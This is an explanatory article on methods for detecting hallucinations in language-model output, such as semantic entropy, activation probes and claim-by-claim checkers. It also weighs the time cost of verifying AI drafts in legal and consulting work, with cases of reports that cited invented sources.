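Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable passages as hallucinations when they tested the detectors. GPT-4-Turbo did best, with a balanced accuracy of 57.7 percent, where guessing gives 50. Vectara's commercial detector reached 55.7 percent and GPT-3.5-Turbo 44.9 percent. These scores are low partly because of how the summaries were selected. When two detectors disagree about a summary, one must be wrong, so a set full of disagreements pulls their average accuracy towards 50 percent. The results show that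 the detectors were of little use on hard cases, but they may still be useful on ordinary ones.

The specialists also found the task hard. When they first worked independently, their agreement in some batches was no better than chance. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced professionals can miss hallucinations.

### Asking the model again

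A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Detectors based on repeated sampling look for this variation. The best-known method comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
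2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Compute how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simplest version, the spread is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. This is the semantic entropy. It is zero if all answers mean the same thing and grows as they diverge.

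Suppose the manager asks ten times what it costs to leave the contract in month 8. If five answers give 16,000 euros, three give 24,000 and two give 64,000, the semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Are they supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 euros (5), 24,000 euros (3), 64,000 euros (2) | 1.03 | No |
| 16,000 euros, in ten different wordings | 0 | No |
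| The contract has no rule on this, in ten different wordings | 0 | Yes |

Without grouping by meaning, ten wordings of the same answer would count as ten different answers and give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, even though the model is consistent. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 for picking out wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. The models tested are now old, and they answered from memory rather than from a supplied document.

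The method misses the case in the second row of the table. It doesn't check answers against the contract, so it can't distinguish a consistent error from a consistent correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that it detects only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. The 16,000-euro fee may well be a consistent error.

Models can also be consistently wrong on questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. In three small models, they found high-certainty errors at rates of 9 to 43 percent. Some methods for reducing hallucinations did well on average but unusually badly on these errors. Certainty also depends on the settings. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports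 that one model had even more confident errors at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers vary less.

Semantic entropy is one of many uncertainty estimators, which estimate how unsure a model is. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 of them on four tasks, one that provided a source text (RAGTruth) and three that didn't. Some estimators used the probabilities of the words in the answer, some compared repeated answers, and others asked the model whether its answer was right. They were least informative on RAGTruth, the task closest to questions about a contract.

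For Llama 2 13B, the best estimator on RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.69, and counting the tokens in the answer did better, at 0.75. Longer answers have more room for errors. Hallucinations appeared in 27 percent of the shortest fifth of answers and 85 percent of the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, the token count was almost useless. The probability of the whole answer was still informative at every length for a Mistral model, but not for either Llama model.

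Agnimo and colleagues also separated answers that contradicted the source from answers that added something it didn't contain. The estimators ranked similarly on both, and detection worked best when an answer had both kinds of error. All three models were small and came out in 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. The basic problem will probably remain, because a model's uncertainty can be low even when the source doesn't support its answer.

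### Reading the model's internal activity

As a neural network processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small calculation or classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether an answer is supported. Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which customers of closed models such as ChatGPT don't have.

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, describe a probe that works in four steps. It averages the activations for the most distinctive words of the answer. It turns the source into a vector of the same length. It measures the distance between the two, and it flags the answer if the distance exceeds a threshold set on 200 labelled examples. The distance is

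D = √((a − s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − s))

where a is the vector for the answer, s is the one for the source, and Σ describes how much the differences normally vary in each direction. With a single number instead of a vector, D would be the difference divided by its usual spread. A gap of 2 would count as 4 where the spread is 0.5, but only as 1 where the spread is 2.

With Llama 3 8B and questions about biomedical abstracts, the probe had an AUC of 0.942, almost the same as a GPT-4o judge's 0.948. The probe took less than a millisecond, while the judge took about five seconds.

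A harder test started with 400 supported examples from each of two collections. The researchers made three unsupported versions of each example: one with a contradiction, one with a source on a similar topic that didn't contain the answer, and one with only part of the evidence. The table shows the range of AUCs across four models for distinguishing supported answers from each type of unsupported answer.

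| What was wrong | Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | Questions that need two documents (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| The source contradicts the answer | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99 |
| The source lacks the answer | 0.95–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 |
| The source has part of the evidence | 0.92–0.98 | 0.82–0.86 |

For the questions that need two documents, partial evidence meant one of them was missing. The 16,000-euro fee is similar because the contract contains the price and the date but not the rule that would connect them.

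One example in the paper shows how hard partial evidence is to judge. The only information in the source is that researchers evaluated a therapy in 100 patients, and the answer is that the therapy reduces mortality. The probe narrowly rejected this answer, which had a distance of 5.9 against a threshold of about 5.4. The paper lists the rejection as a false alarm, but by the definition used here it was correct, because nothing in the source supports the answer.

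These results may be too optimistic, because the researchers constructed the errors by keeping the answer the same and changing the source. When a model invents an exit fee, it builds the fee from the contract it has just processed, so the answer may be much closer to the source. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace each part of an answer back through the network's calculations to estimate how much each passage of the source, and each earlier part of the answer, contributed to it. They observe that hallucinated parts depend more on what the model has already written and less on the source. A small language model then uses these connections to label each part. This might catch claim (d), that the fee is standard in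 the industry. The fee itself would be harder to catch, because it does depend on figures in the contract.

### Errors that the annotators missed

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need to know which passages are unsupported. According to the newsletter cobusgreyling, two people independently labelled each answer in RAGTruth, and they agreed on 91.8 percent of answers and 78.8 percent of individual passages. But the labels could still miss errors that both people overlooked.

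The original annotators overlooked many hallucinations. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when new annotators went through 408 of the answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. The enlarged set is called RAGTruth++. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then reviewed a broader set of 2,675 answers. A language model's judgements differed from the original labels on 1,546 of them, and two of the researchers examined each of those. In 676 answers, about a quarter of the whole set, they marked at least one hallucination where the original annotators had marked none.

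They added 3,540 passages in all and sorted them by type:

| Type | Share of added passages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6% | The "easiest" place to enter a country becomes a "common route" |
| Error in numbers or logic | 25.4% | 100 people, of whom 5 were crew, become "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% | A discussion of whether a group could sue becomes a statement about its legal position |
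| Interference from training | 8.1% | "Joe Doe" becomes the more familiar "John Doe" |
| Other | 10.3% | – |

These errors are plausible almost by definition, since they got past people whose job was to find them. But some of the added labels may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight, and the reviewers may have been influenced by knowing which answers a language model had questioned. They also left the other 1,129 answers unchanged after spot-checking 70 of them, so errors that both the original annotators and the language model missed may remain.

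Incomplete labels distort every test that relies on them. When a real error is left unmarked, the test records a false alarm if a detector flags it and a correct pass if the detector misses it. The studies by Sinha and by Agnimo and colleagues both used RAGTruth data with the original kind of labels, so their results on that data are less certain than they look.

### Checking one claim at a time

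RT4CHART is also the name of a detector that Yu, Zhang and colleagues built and tested on the new labels. A language model splits the answer into claims and compares each with overlapping stretches of the source, 25 sentences at a time. It then checks each claim against the whole source, because the evidence may be scattered. For example, one sentence may limit a trial extension to new users who have verified their identity, and a later one may set its length at seven days. The detector labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless, and flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or baseless.

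In the table, recall is the share of hallucinated answers that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. SelfCheckGPT is a repeated-sampling method, and LettuceDetect is a small model trained to mark unsupported passages.

| Detector | Precision, RAGTruth++ | Recall, RAGTruth++ | Precision, larger set | Recall, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3% | 14.3% | 100% | 16.7% |
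| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| Vectara's detector | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, single prompt | 86.1% | 63.0% | – | – |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 80.8% | 98.3% | 66.3% | 99.2% |

The older methods rarely raise a false alarm but miss most of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth++. Yu, Zhang and colleagues report that RT4CHART beats the best of them by 83 percent on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Most of that gain seems to come from using a language model as the judge, since GPT-4o mini with a single prompt scored 0.727, not far below RT4CHART's 0.776. RT4CHART's extra steps helped much more with locating the error within the answer, where it scored 0.404 and the single prompt scored 0.081.

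RT4CHART can miss plausible errors because it may treat a cautious statement in the source and a firm one in the answer as equivalent, so "may close" and "will close" can pass as the same claim. It also raises false alarms when the source repeats or contradicts itself. When it labels a claim baseless, it has no sentence from the source to show as evidence, so a manager who doubts the verdict on the exit fee has to read the whole contract.

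### Why most flags can be wrong

A precision of 80 percent or more depends on how common hallucinations are. The 408 answers in RAGTruth++ average about two unsupported passages each. When errors are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of both the flags and the measured hallucination rate.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a detector catches 70 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It catches 14 and misses 6. It also flags 49 of the 980 supported claims, so only 14 of its 63 flags are right, or 22 percent. In general, if a share r of claims is unsupported, and the detector flags a share s of those and a share f of the others, then

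precision = s × r ÷ [s × r + f × (1 − r)]

| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 45 | 61% |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 49 | 22% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 50 | 7% |

If 20 of every 1,000 claims are unsupported, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 1.4 percent for half the flags to be correct.

A verdict on a whole report is even less reliable. If one flagged claim is enough to flag the report, and false alarms are independent and occur on 5 percent of supported claims, a report with 50 supported claims and no errors has a 92 percent chance of being flagged (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Someone who gets a warning on nearly every report will soon stop reading the warnings. To reduce what they call alert fatigue, Paudel and colleagues want detectors to recognise harmless sentences such as "I'd be happy to help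 with your question", which might otherwise be flagged because no source supports them.

### What an imperfect detector is good for

The same numbers look better for a reader who has time to check 63 of the 1,000 claims. A random 63 would include one or two unsupported claims, while the 63 that the detector flagged include 14, about eleven times as many. A reader with less time can start with the highest scores, if the detector provides scores and not just verdicts. Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend using RT4CHART this way, to decide what to look at first, and not to replace thorough human review where mistakes could have serious consequences.

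Detectors have also improved. The best detector in the original FaithBench test was barely better than guessing, but FaithJudge, using human labels, later reached 84 percent on the same kind of summaries. On RAGTruth++, changing the model inside RT4CHART from GPT-4o mini to GLM-4.7 raised recall from 72 to 98 percent and lowered precision by less than four points. On the larger set, where recall was already high, the same change lowered precision by twelve points. Neither model is among today's strongest, so a stronger one might well do better.

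The 6 unsupported claims that the detector misses are probably harder than average for a reader to catch too. Suppose a reader who checked everything would overlook 60 percent of unsupported claims. If the detector and the reader missed errors independently, both would miss 18 percent (0.3 × 0.6), or between three and four of the 20. If the reader missed everything the detector missed, all 6 would get through. Plausible errors bring the number closer to 6, because a claim that resembles the source and fits what usually appears in such documents is hard for both to catch. A reader who has checked the flagged claims should therefore keep some time for unflagged ones about money and deadlines.

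## What checking costs in knowledge-intensive business tasks

Checking a long report claim by claim, with or without a detector, can take up the hours that the language model was supposed to save. How much time is still saved depends on the task. In knowledge-intensive tasks, such as legal research, an audit or a market analysis, the value of the work depends on correct statements drawn from documents or expertise, and one wrong statement can make a legal memo worse than no memo. An advertising slogan, by contrast, doesn't have to be checked against a source.

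### When a draft saves time

Using a model pays if the time it saves is greater than the time spent on checking plus the expected loss from errors that survive the check:

H − D > V + q × L

H is the time the task takes by hand, D the time to get a draft from the model, and V the time spent checking it. The probability that a serious error survives the check is q, and L is the loss such an error causes. H, D, V and L are measured in hours of work.

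Suppose a memo takes 5 hours to write by hand, while a model draft takes 0.5 hours and a full check of it takes 3 hours. Suppose also that an error left in the final memo leads to a loss of 50 hours, and that the chance of such an error is 2 percent with the check and 20 percent without it.

| | Writing | Checking | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5 | – | – | 5 |
| Model draft, full check | 0.5 | 3 | 0.02 × 50 = 1 | 4.5 |
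| Model draft, no check | 0.5 | – | 0.20 × 50 = 10 | 10.5 |

The checked draft saves half an hour. The unchecked one costs more than twice as much as writing by hand, although it looks like the fastest of the three on the day. (The table assumes, generously, that people who write by hand make no costly errors.)

Saving half an hour is a small gain, and it would disappear if the check took 3.5 hours. But if the check took one hour and caught just as much, the total would fall to 2.5 hours, half the time needed to write the memo by hand. So for a memo like this one, a quick way to check matters more than a faster draft.

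Whether a draft is worth checking depends on how much time an error would lose. If the loss is less than about 17 hours per error, using the draft unchecked takes less time overall. Court sanctions for false citations raise a lawyer's loss well above that. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) attributes lawyers' continued checking to these penalties, though the many filings with invented cases show that not every lawyer checks.

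*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts a stopwatch view of AI, which counts only the time saved, with a ledger view, which also counts the extra errors that get through. Dividing the time saved by the number of added errors gives the break-even defect cost, the hours lost per error at which the gain disappears. This is 75 hours for the checked memo, which saves 1.5 hours of working time and adds 0.02 errors, and 22.5 hours for the unchecked memo, which saves 4.5 hours and adds 0.2 errors.

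A 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with consultants at Boston Consulting Group is the classic example of why time saved can be misleading on its own. Lijo recounts that on a task beyond the model's ability, consultants who used it were faster but more often wrong. If a model saves an hour per task but raises the share of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, using it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer sets the work back by less than 10 hours on average. Current models can do much that was out of reach in 2023, but the same calculation applies to tasks they still can't do.

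Checking also limits how much a faster model can help. Lijo calculates that on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from professional jobs, review time alone caps the speedup from GPT-5 at a factor of 3.6 if someone reviews every output. Even if drafts were instant and never needed correction, reviewing them would take about 28 percent of the time needed to do the work by hand. For the memo, the cap is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7.

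### How much checking is enough

A manager can also choose a partial check. In Lijo's model of checking, a better language model saves checking time but doesn't change the share of errors that a worker lets through, as long as the worker knows the error rate and checking is worthwhile at all.

A simple version shows why. Suppose each hour of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. In the memo example, three hours reduce the chance of an error from 20 to 2 percent, a factor of 10. If e is the chance of an error in the draft and t the hours spent checking, the total cost is

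D + t + L × e × 10^(−t/3)

Checking is worthwhile as long as another minute of it prevents at least a minute of expected loss. With L at 50 hours, this holds until the remaining chance of an error falls to about 2.6 percent, whatever the chance was at the start.

| Chance of an error in the draft | Best checking time | Chance after the check | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 hours | 2.6% | 4.5 hours |
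| 10% | 1.8 hours | 2.6% | 3.6 hours |
| 5% | 0.8 hours | 2.6% | 2.7 hours |
| 1% | none | 1% | 1.0 hour |

Each halving of the error rate saves a little under an hour, until checking stops being worthwhile.

Too much trust leads workers to check too little. A worker who believes the error rate is 5 percent when it is 20 percent will check for 0.8 hours instead of 2.7. This saves 1.8 hours of checking but raises the combined loss from checking and surviving errors by about 2.1 hours, because the chance of a surviving error is now over 10 percent.

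The assumption that each hour of checking removes the same fraction of errors is probably too optimistic, because reviewers catch the obvious errors in the first hour and take longer to find the plausible ones.

### The verification-value paradox

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that in law there is often nothing left of the saving. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, holds that gains in efficiency "will be met by a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output. With the details that LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes, the argument runs as follows:

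1. A language model reproduces patterns in its training data and has no structural link to the facts, so any output may be wrong. This applies to tools built for lawyers too.
2. Nobody can see how the model reached its output, so lawyers can't judge the output by the reasoning behind it.
3. Lawyers have duties of honesty and integrity and must not mislead the court, so they have to stand by everything they submit.
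4. They must therefore check the output by hand. Automated checks don't remove this cost, because they may have the same flaws.
5. The net value of the model is the efficiency gain minus the cost of checking, and the more important the output, the more important it is to check it.
6. In legal practice, the net value will therefore often be negligible.

Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in the commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). The term is accurate because the conclusion depends on how long checks take, and the argument includes no measurements of checking time.

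The duties and the risk of error are real. The argument about opacity is weaker, because a lawyer can compare a quotation with a judgment without understanding neural networks. Automated checks currently fall short. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested systems on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which the researchers had inserted false citations. The best system reached an F1 score of 68.8 percent, and misrepresented content was the hardest error to detect. But an imperfect checker can still save a lawyer time by identifying the worst citations to check first.

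The need to check everything in a model's answer is a weak reason to conclude that the answer has no net value. LLRX illustrates this reasoning with a legal research task that takes 10 hours by hand. The model's answer has 25 citations, and confirming that each case exists and supports its point could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation. At five minutes each, the check would take about two hours. A lawyer working by hand would also have read those cases within the original 10 hours, so both totals include that reading time.

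"More important" and "more efficient" can also have opposite effects on the best amount of checking. In the simple model above, doubling the time lost to an error adds about 0.9 hours of checking, and once that loss exceeds about 76 hours, writing by hand takes less time overall. Beyond that point, Yuvaraj's conclusion holds, at least if people make no errors of their own. But when efficiency grows because the model makes fewer errors, the best amount of checking falls.

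### What tests of legal research tools have found

Yuvaraj cites a finding from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in a law journal in 2025) that tools made for law firms hallucinate 17 to 33 percent of the time. Vendors had advertised RAG tools as avoiding or even eliminating hallucinations. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to three of these tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, so the figures combine both kinds of error.

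| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

The questions were deliberately hard, so these rates do not reflect a lawyer's ordinary work. The tools have also changed. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates two products, CoCounsel and Protégé.

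Some of the errors take time to find. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Because the case exists, only someone who reads it will notice the error. Some statements that rested on overruled cases had no citation, and Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppresses citations to such cases. If so, the claims most likely to be false are the hardest to look up. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, so lawyers had more to check.

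In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) report a newer test of two commercial tools and STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether US states have particular rules on unemployment insurance. They took the reference answers from a survey that attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling.

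| Tool | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools create different work for a lawyer. Westlaw's tool found most of the rules, but half its "yes" answers were wrong, so someone has to check every one. It accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. Lexis's tool missed 71 percent of the rules, and finding those means redoing the survey. The vendors promise fifty-state surveys that take minutes or save "hours or even days", but Afane and colleagues warn that making corrections may cancel that advantage.

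Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors of commission, such as false statements, from errors of omission, such as missing authorities. A reviewer can check a false statement on the page, but can find a missing authority only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to do. A full check for omissions therefore takes about as much work as writing by hand.

### Cheap checks, quoted passages and human errors

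One objection to Yuvaraj is that some outputs are easy to check. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) accepts the paradox for core legal work but describes the burden of checking low-stakes tasks as light. Answers to some research questions are also easy to check. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) asked ChatGPT for a section of Washington's state code. The first answer was wrong, but with some "babysitting" the defender got the right one fairly quickly. Another public defender in the same study described errors that take more work to catch, saying the tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" they are cited for.

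Tools can also make checking easier by quoting the exact passage. STARA gives a citation for each rule it reports, so Afane and colleagues could review all 181 of its apparent false alarms. They had no such passage to check for the 69 rules it missed. Even with a quotation, the reader still has to check what the passage means. In one of its errors, Westlaw's tool cited a real passage about what the defendant had announced but presented it as the court's view.

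The strongest objection is that people make costly errors too. Of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 turned out to be real rules that the government attorneys had missed. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy from 83 to 92 percent. (The commercial tools would have gained less. On three of the questions, only 5 of 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw were real rules.)

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with lawyers who worked without generative AI, on 200 research questions. The products scored 74 to 78 percent and the lawyers scored 69 percent. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost points for omissions, Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one of the vendors, and the market leaders were all absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is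 out*. Even so, the lawyers' score makes it hard to defend the assumption that human work has no errors.

Human errors belong on the other side of the condition, which then becomes

D + V + q × L < H + q_h × L

where q_h is the chance of a costly error in work done by hand. If that chance is 2 percent, the memo costs 6 hours by hand instead of 5, and the checked draft saves 1.5 hours instead of 0.5. A fair estimate of the human error rate can therefore triple the gain.

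Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) argues that checking is nothing new, because lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. It also claims that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, which is in tension with the first point. In the comments, a lawyer with over three decades in practice replies that checking a model's citations is a different burden, because textbooks cite real cases, while a model may invent one, and it can take quite a while to establish that a case doesn't exist.

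*Who Checks the Citations?* found no consistent fall in false legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. These findings weaken Slaw's additional objection that the hallucination studies are dated, although later models may do better.

On this evidence, the paradox describes legal research fairly well when errors are expensive, omissions matter and nobody knows the tool's error rate. It describes legal work as a whole poorly, and Yuvaraj's "often" is too strong without measurements of how long the checks take.

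### Time lost to rework

An error that the model's user misses often harms someone else. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that productivity studies measure only the immediate user and leave out the judges, managers, clients and colleagues who have to check, correct or reject the output. If a consultant saves four hours on a report but a client loses six hours dealing with its errors, such a study would record only the four hours saved.

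Rework can also slow down a whole office even when the average task gets faster. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this effect in work where AI shortens the first draft but some errors survive review and have to be corrected later. In such cases, average time savings overstate the gain because they don't reflect how unevenly the time is distributed.

The memo shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one lawyer gets a memo every 6 hours on average, at random times, and has to fix any surviving error personally, which takes the full 50 hours. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a memo waits before the lawyer starts on it:

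W = λ × E[S²] ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × E[S]))

Here λ is the number of memos arriving per hour, E[S] is the average time per memo, and E[S²] is the average of the squared times, which gives the rare long jobs great weight.

| | Average time per memo | Average wait before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, always 5 hours | 5.0 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Checked draft: 3.5 hours, or 53.5 in 2% of cases | 4.5 hours | 23.1 hours |

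The lawyer does less work per memo, but clients wait almost twice as long, because one memo in fifty delays every memo behind it by more than a week of working time.

The best measurements of lost time come from software development, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarises several. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced developers were 19 percent slower with AI tools (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent) but believed they had been 20 percent faster. METR's follow-up in 2026 became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI. In a Google survey of about 39,000 professionals, 75 percent felt more productive, but each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent drop in work delivered and a 7.2 percent drop in software stability.

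The survey result is only a correlation, and newer tools have since surpassed those tested in the trial. Programmers can also run their code to see whether it works, but a legal memo can't be tested that way, so the figures don't transfer directly to such work. The gap between measured and perceived speed is the finding most likely to carry over, because users notice how quickly a draft appears and tend to forget the time they spend fixing it.

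### Adoption grows anyway

Professionals who could use these tools often doubt them because of inaccuracy. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85 percent of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research, because of hallucinations, missed legal context and incomplete output. Williams cites a 2026 survey of in-house legal leaders in which the main obstacle for those who had not adopted AI was uncertainty about which tools are useful for legal work.

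Use has grown quickly all the same. Williams collects these figures:

| Group | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals using generative AI | 14% | 26% (2025) |
| Legal aid professionals in Illinois | 90% reported little or no use (2024) | 74% reported use (2025) |
| US federal civil complaints that a detector flagged as containing AI text | about 1% (2023) | about 18% (2026) |

A later survey put organisation-wide use at roughly 40 percent in 2026, but that figure and the 26 percent measure slightly different things, so they don't show a clear trend. The complaints come from a sample of 1,600, and detectors of AI text make mistakes. Even so, all the figures suggest the same conclusion.

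Use of the tools can grow even while people doubt them, if people use them mainly for work that is easy to check. A more worrying explanation is that firms don't know what they are getting. In the survey of in-house leaders, 83 percent couldn't measure whether their AI spending was working. An office that records the hours saved on drafts, but not the hours clients or colleagues spend on corrections, will see a gain even if the corrections take longer than the drafting time saved.

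### How firms adapt

Williams lists what a lawyer can do when checking takes a lot of work: decline the task, do it without the tool, split it up and use the tool only on the parts that are easy to verify, check everything anyway, or check what can be checked and accept the remaining risk. Splitting the task often looks like the best option. For example, a model can list every deadline in a contract, with clause numbers, and a person can confirm the list in minutes. But someone has to read the contract to judge whether it is missing a clause it should have.

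New Jersey's public defender office explored generated answers, and *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* calls failure rates like those found there unacceptable when the outcome of a case is at stake. A retrieval system avoids part of the problem. It can't misstate a holding because it gives the lawyer the original passages to read, but it saves less time than a finished answer would.

Other firms restrict the model to a closed set of documents. This keeps out random web pages but doesn't guarantee supported answers. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on articles by its vendor's own lawyers, and in the tests by Magesh and colleagues it gave an incomplete answer to 62 percent of the questions. When it answered directly, almost half the answers contained a hallucination. A closed set works best if it is likely to contain the answer and the tool declines to respond when the answer isn't there.

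Quoted evidence makes each check shorter, provided the tool quotes little. Afane and colleagues complain that the commercial tools mixed relevant and marginal sources in long outputs, which gave the reviewer more to read. Software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, leaving the lawyer to judge whether it supports the claim. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that points out facts a summary has left out and claims the testimony doesn't support.

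A firm can also reward abstention when it compares or configures tools. How strongly depends on what an error costs. If looking up an answer by hand takes h hours and acting on a wrong one costs L, the tool should answer only if the probability p that the answer is supported satisfies

p > 1 − h ÷ L

If a lookup takes one hour and an error wastes 50, the confidence threshold for answering is 98 percent. This corresponds to a penalty of 49 points for an unsupported answer in the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose. For an internal note where an error wastes only two hours, the threshold falls to 50 percent, and a tool would be a nuisance if it declined as often as the legal tool should.

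Auditing a sample of a tool's work can show when a firm may check less. Williams reports that the American Bar Association's guidance permits less verification if prior testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on" the tool's results. A short pilot doesn't provide enough testing for that. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of memos contain a costly error, a firm has to check about 150 randomly chosen memos and find no such errors (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). At three hours per memo, the checking takes 450 hours.

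A firm that checks every memo anyway can gather this evidence with little extra work by recording what each check finds. Few seem to do so systematically. Williams describes pilots as private, unrecorded and different every time, and argues that legal aid offices and trial judges shouldn't have to measure error rates themselves when shared tests could do it once for everyone. The results apply only to one tool and one kind of task, and they can become outdated because a model's performance can change while its name stays the same. A firm whose results justified less checking may therefore have to start recording them again after the next update.

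## Unsupported claims in professional work and who answers for them

When a firm skips the check or does it badly, unsupported claims can reach clients, courts and the public. Each of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) has withdrawn a report or corrected references in one. Courts have found invented or misstated legal authorities in more than 2,000 cases. In the best-known cases, several readers missed the error before someone with special knowledge, or a reason to look, noticed it.

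### Deloitte's reports for two governments

A 237-page Deloitte report on how Australia enforces its welfare rules appeared in July 2025. It cost the government about US$290,000. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025).

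A researcher named Rudge noticed the problem after reading in a footnote that Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law in Sydney, had written a book outside her field. Rudge had never heard of the book and concluded that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", according to Fortune (2025). A reader who didn't know Crawford's work would have had no reason to question the footnote.

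Deloitte replaced the report in September, disclosed that it had used a language model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and had to refund part of the fee. It insisted that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content" of the report.

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a 526-page report on staff shortages in health care. Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly 1.6 million dollars for the report and released it in May 2025. Six months later, a local news outlet, the Independent, found that it cited made-up papers, some of them under the names of real researchers. One false reference listed Gail Tomblin Murphy with six co-authors. She had worked with three of them, so anyone who knew the field would have recognised some of the names as belonging together.

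Deloitte Canada replied that AI "was not used to write the report" but had helped with a small number of citations. It promised to correct those and stood by its recommendations. According to Paoli, nobody had announced a refund by late November 2025.

Both firms argued that the references were wrong but the findings were right. This is possible if the consultants based their findings on other evidence and added the references afterwards. But the Independent found that the Canadian report had used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If a conclusion came from a paper that doesn't exist, someone has to find real evidence for the conclusion or delete it, rather than just correct the footnote.

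### Reports checked by a company that sells detectors

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, found the next group of cases. EY's Canadian firm recalled a 2025 report in May 2026, after an investigation estimated that up to 60 percent of its references were hallucinated, according to AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial*. The report also contradicted itself. Its summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at more than 200 billion US dollars, with 30 to 50 percent of the points unused, but later pages gave the same value for the unused points alone. Reviewers could have caught this by comparing the summary with those pages.

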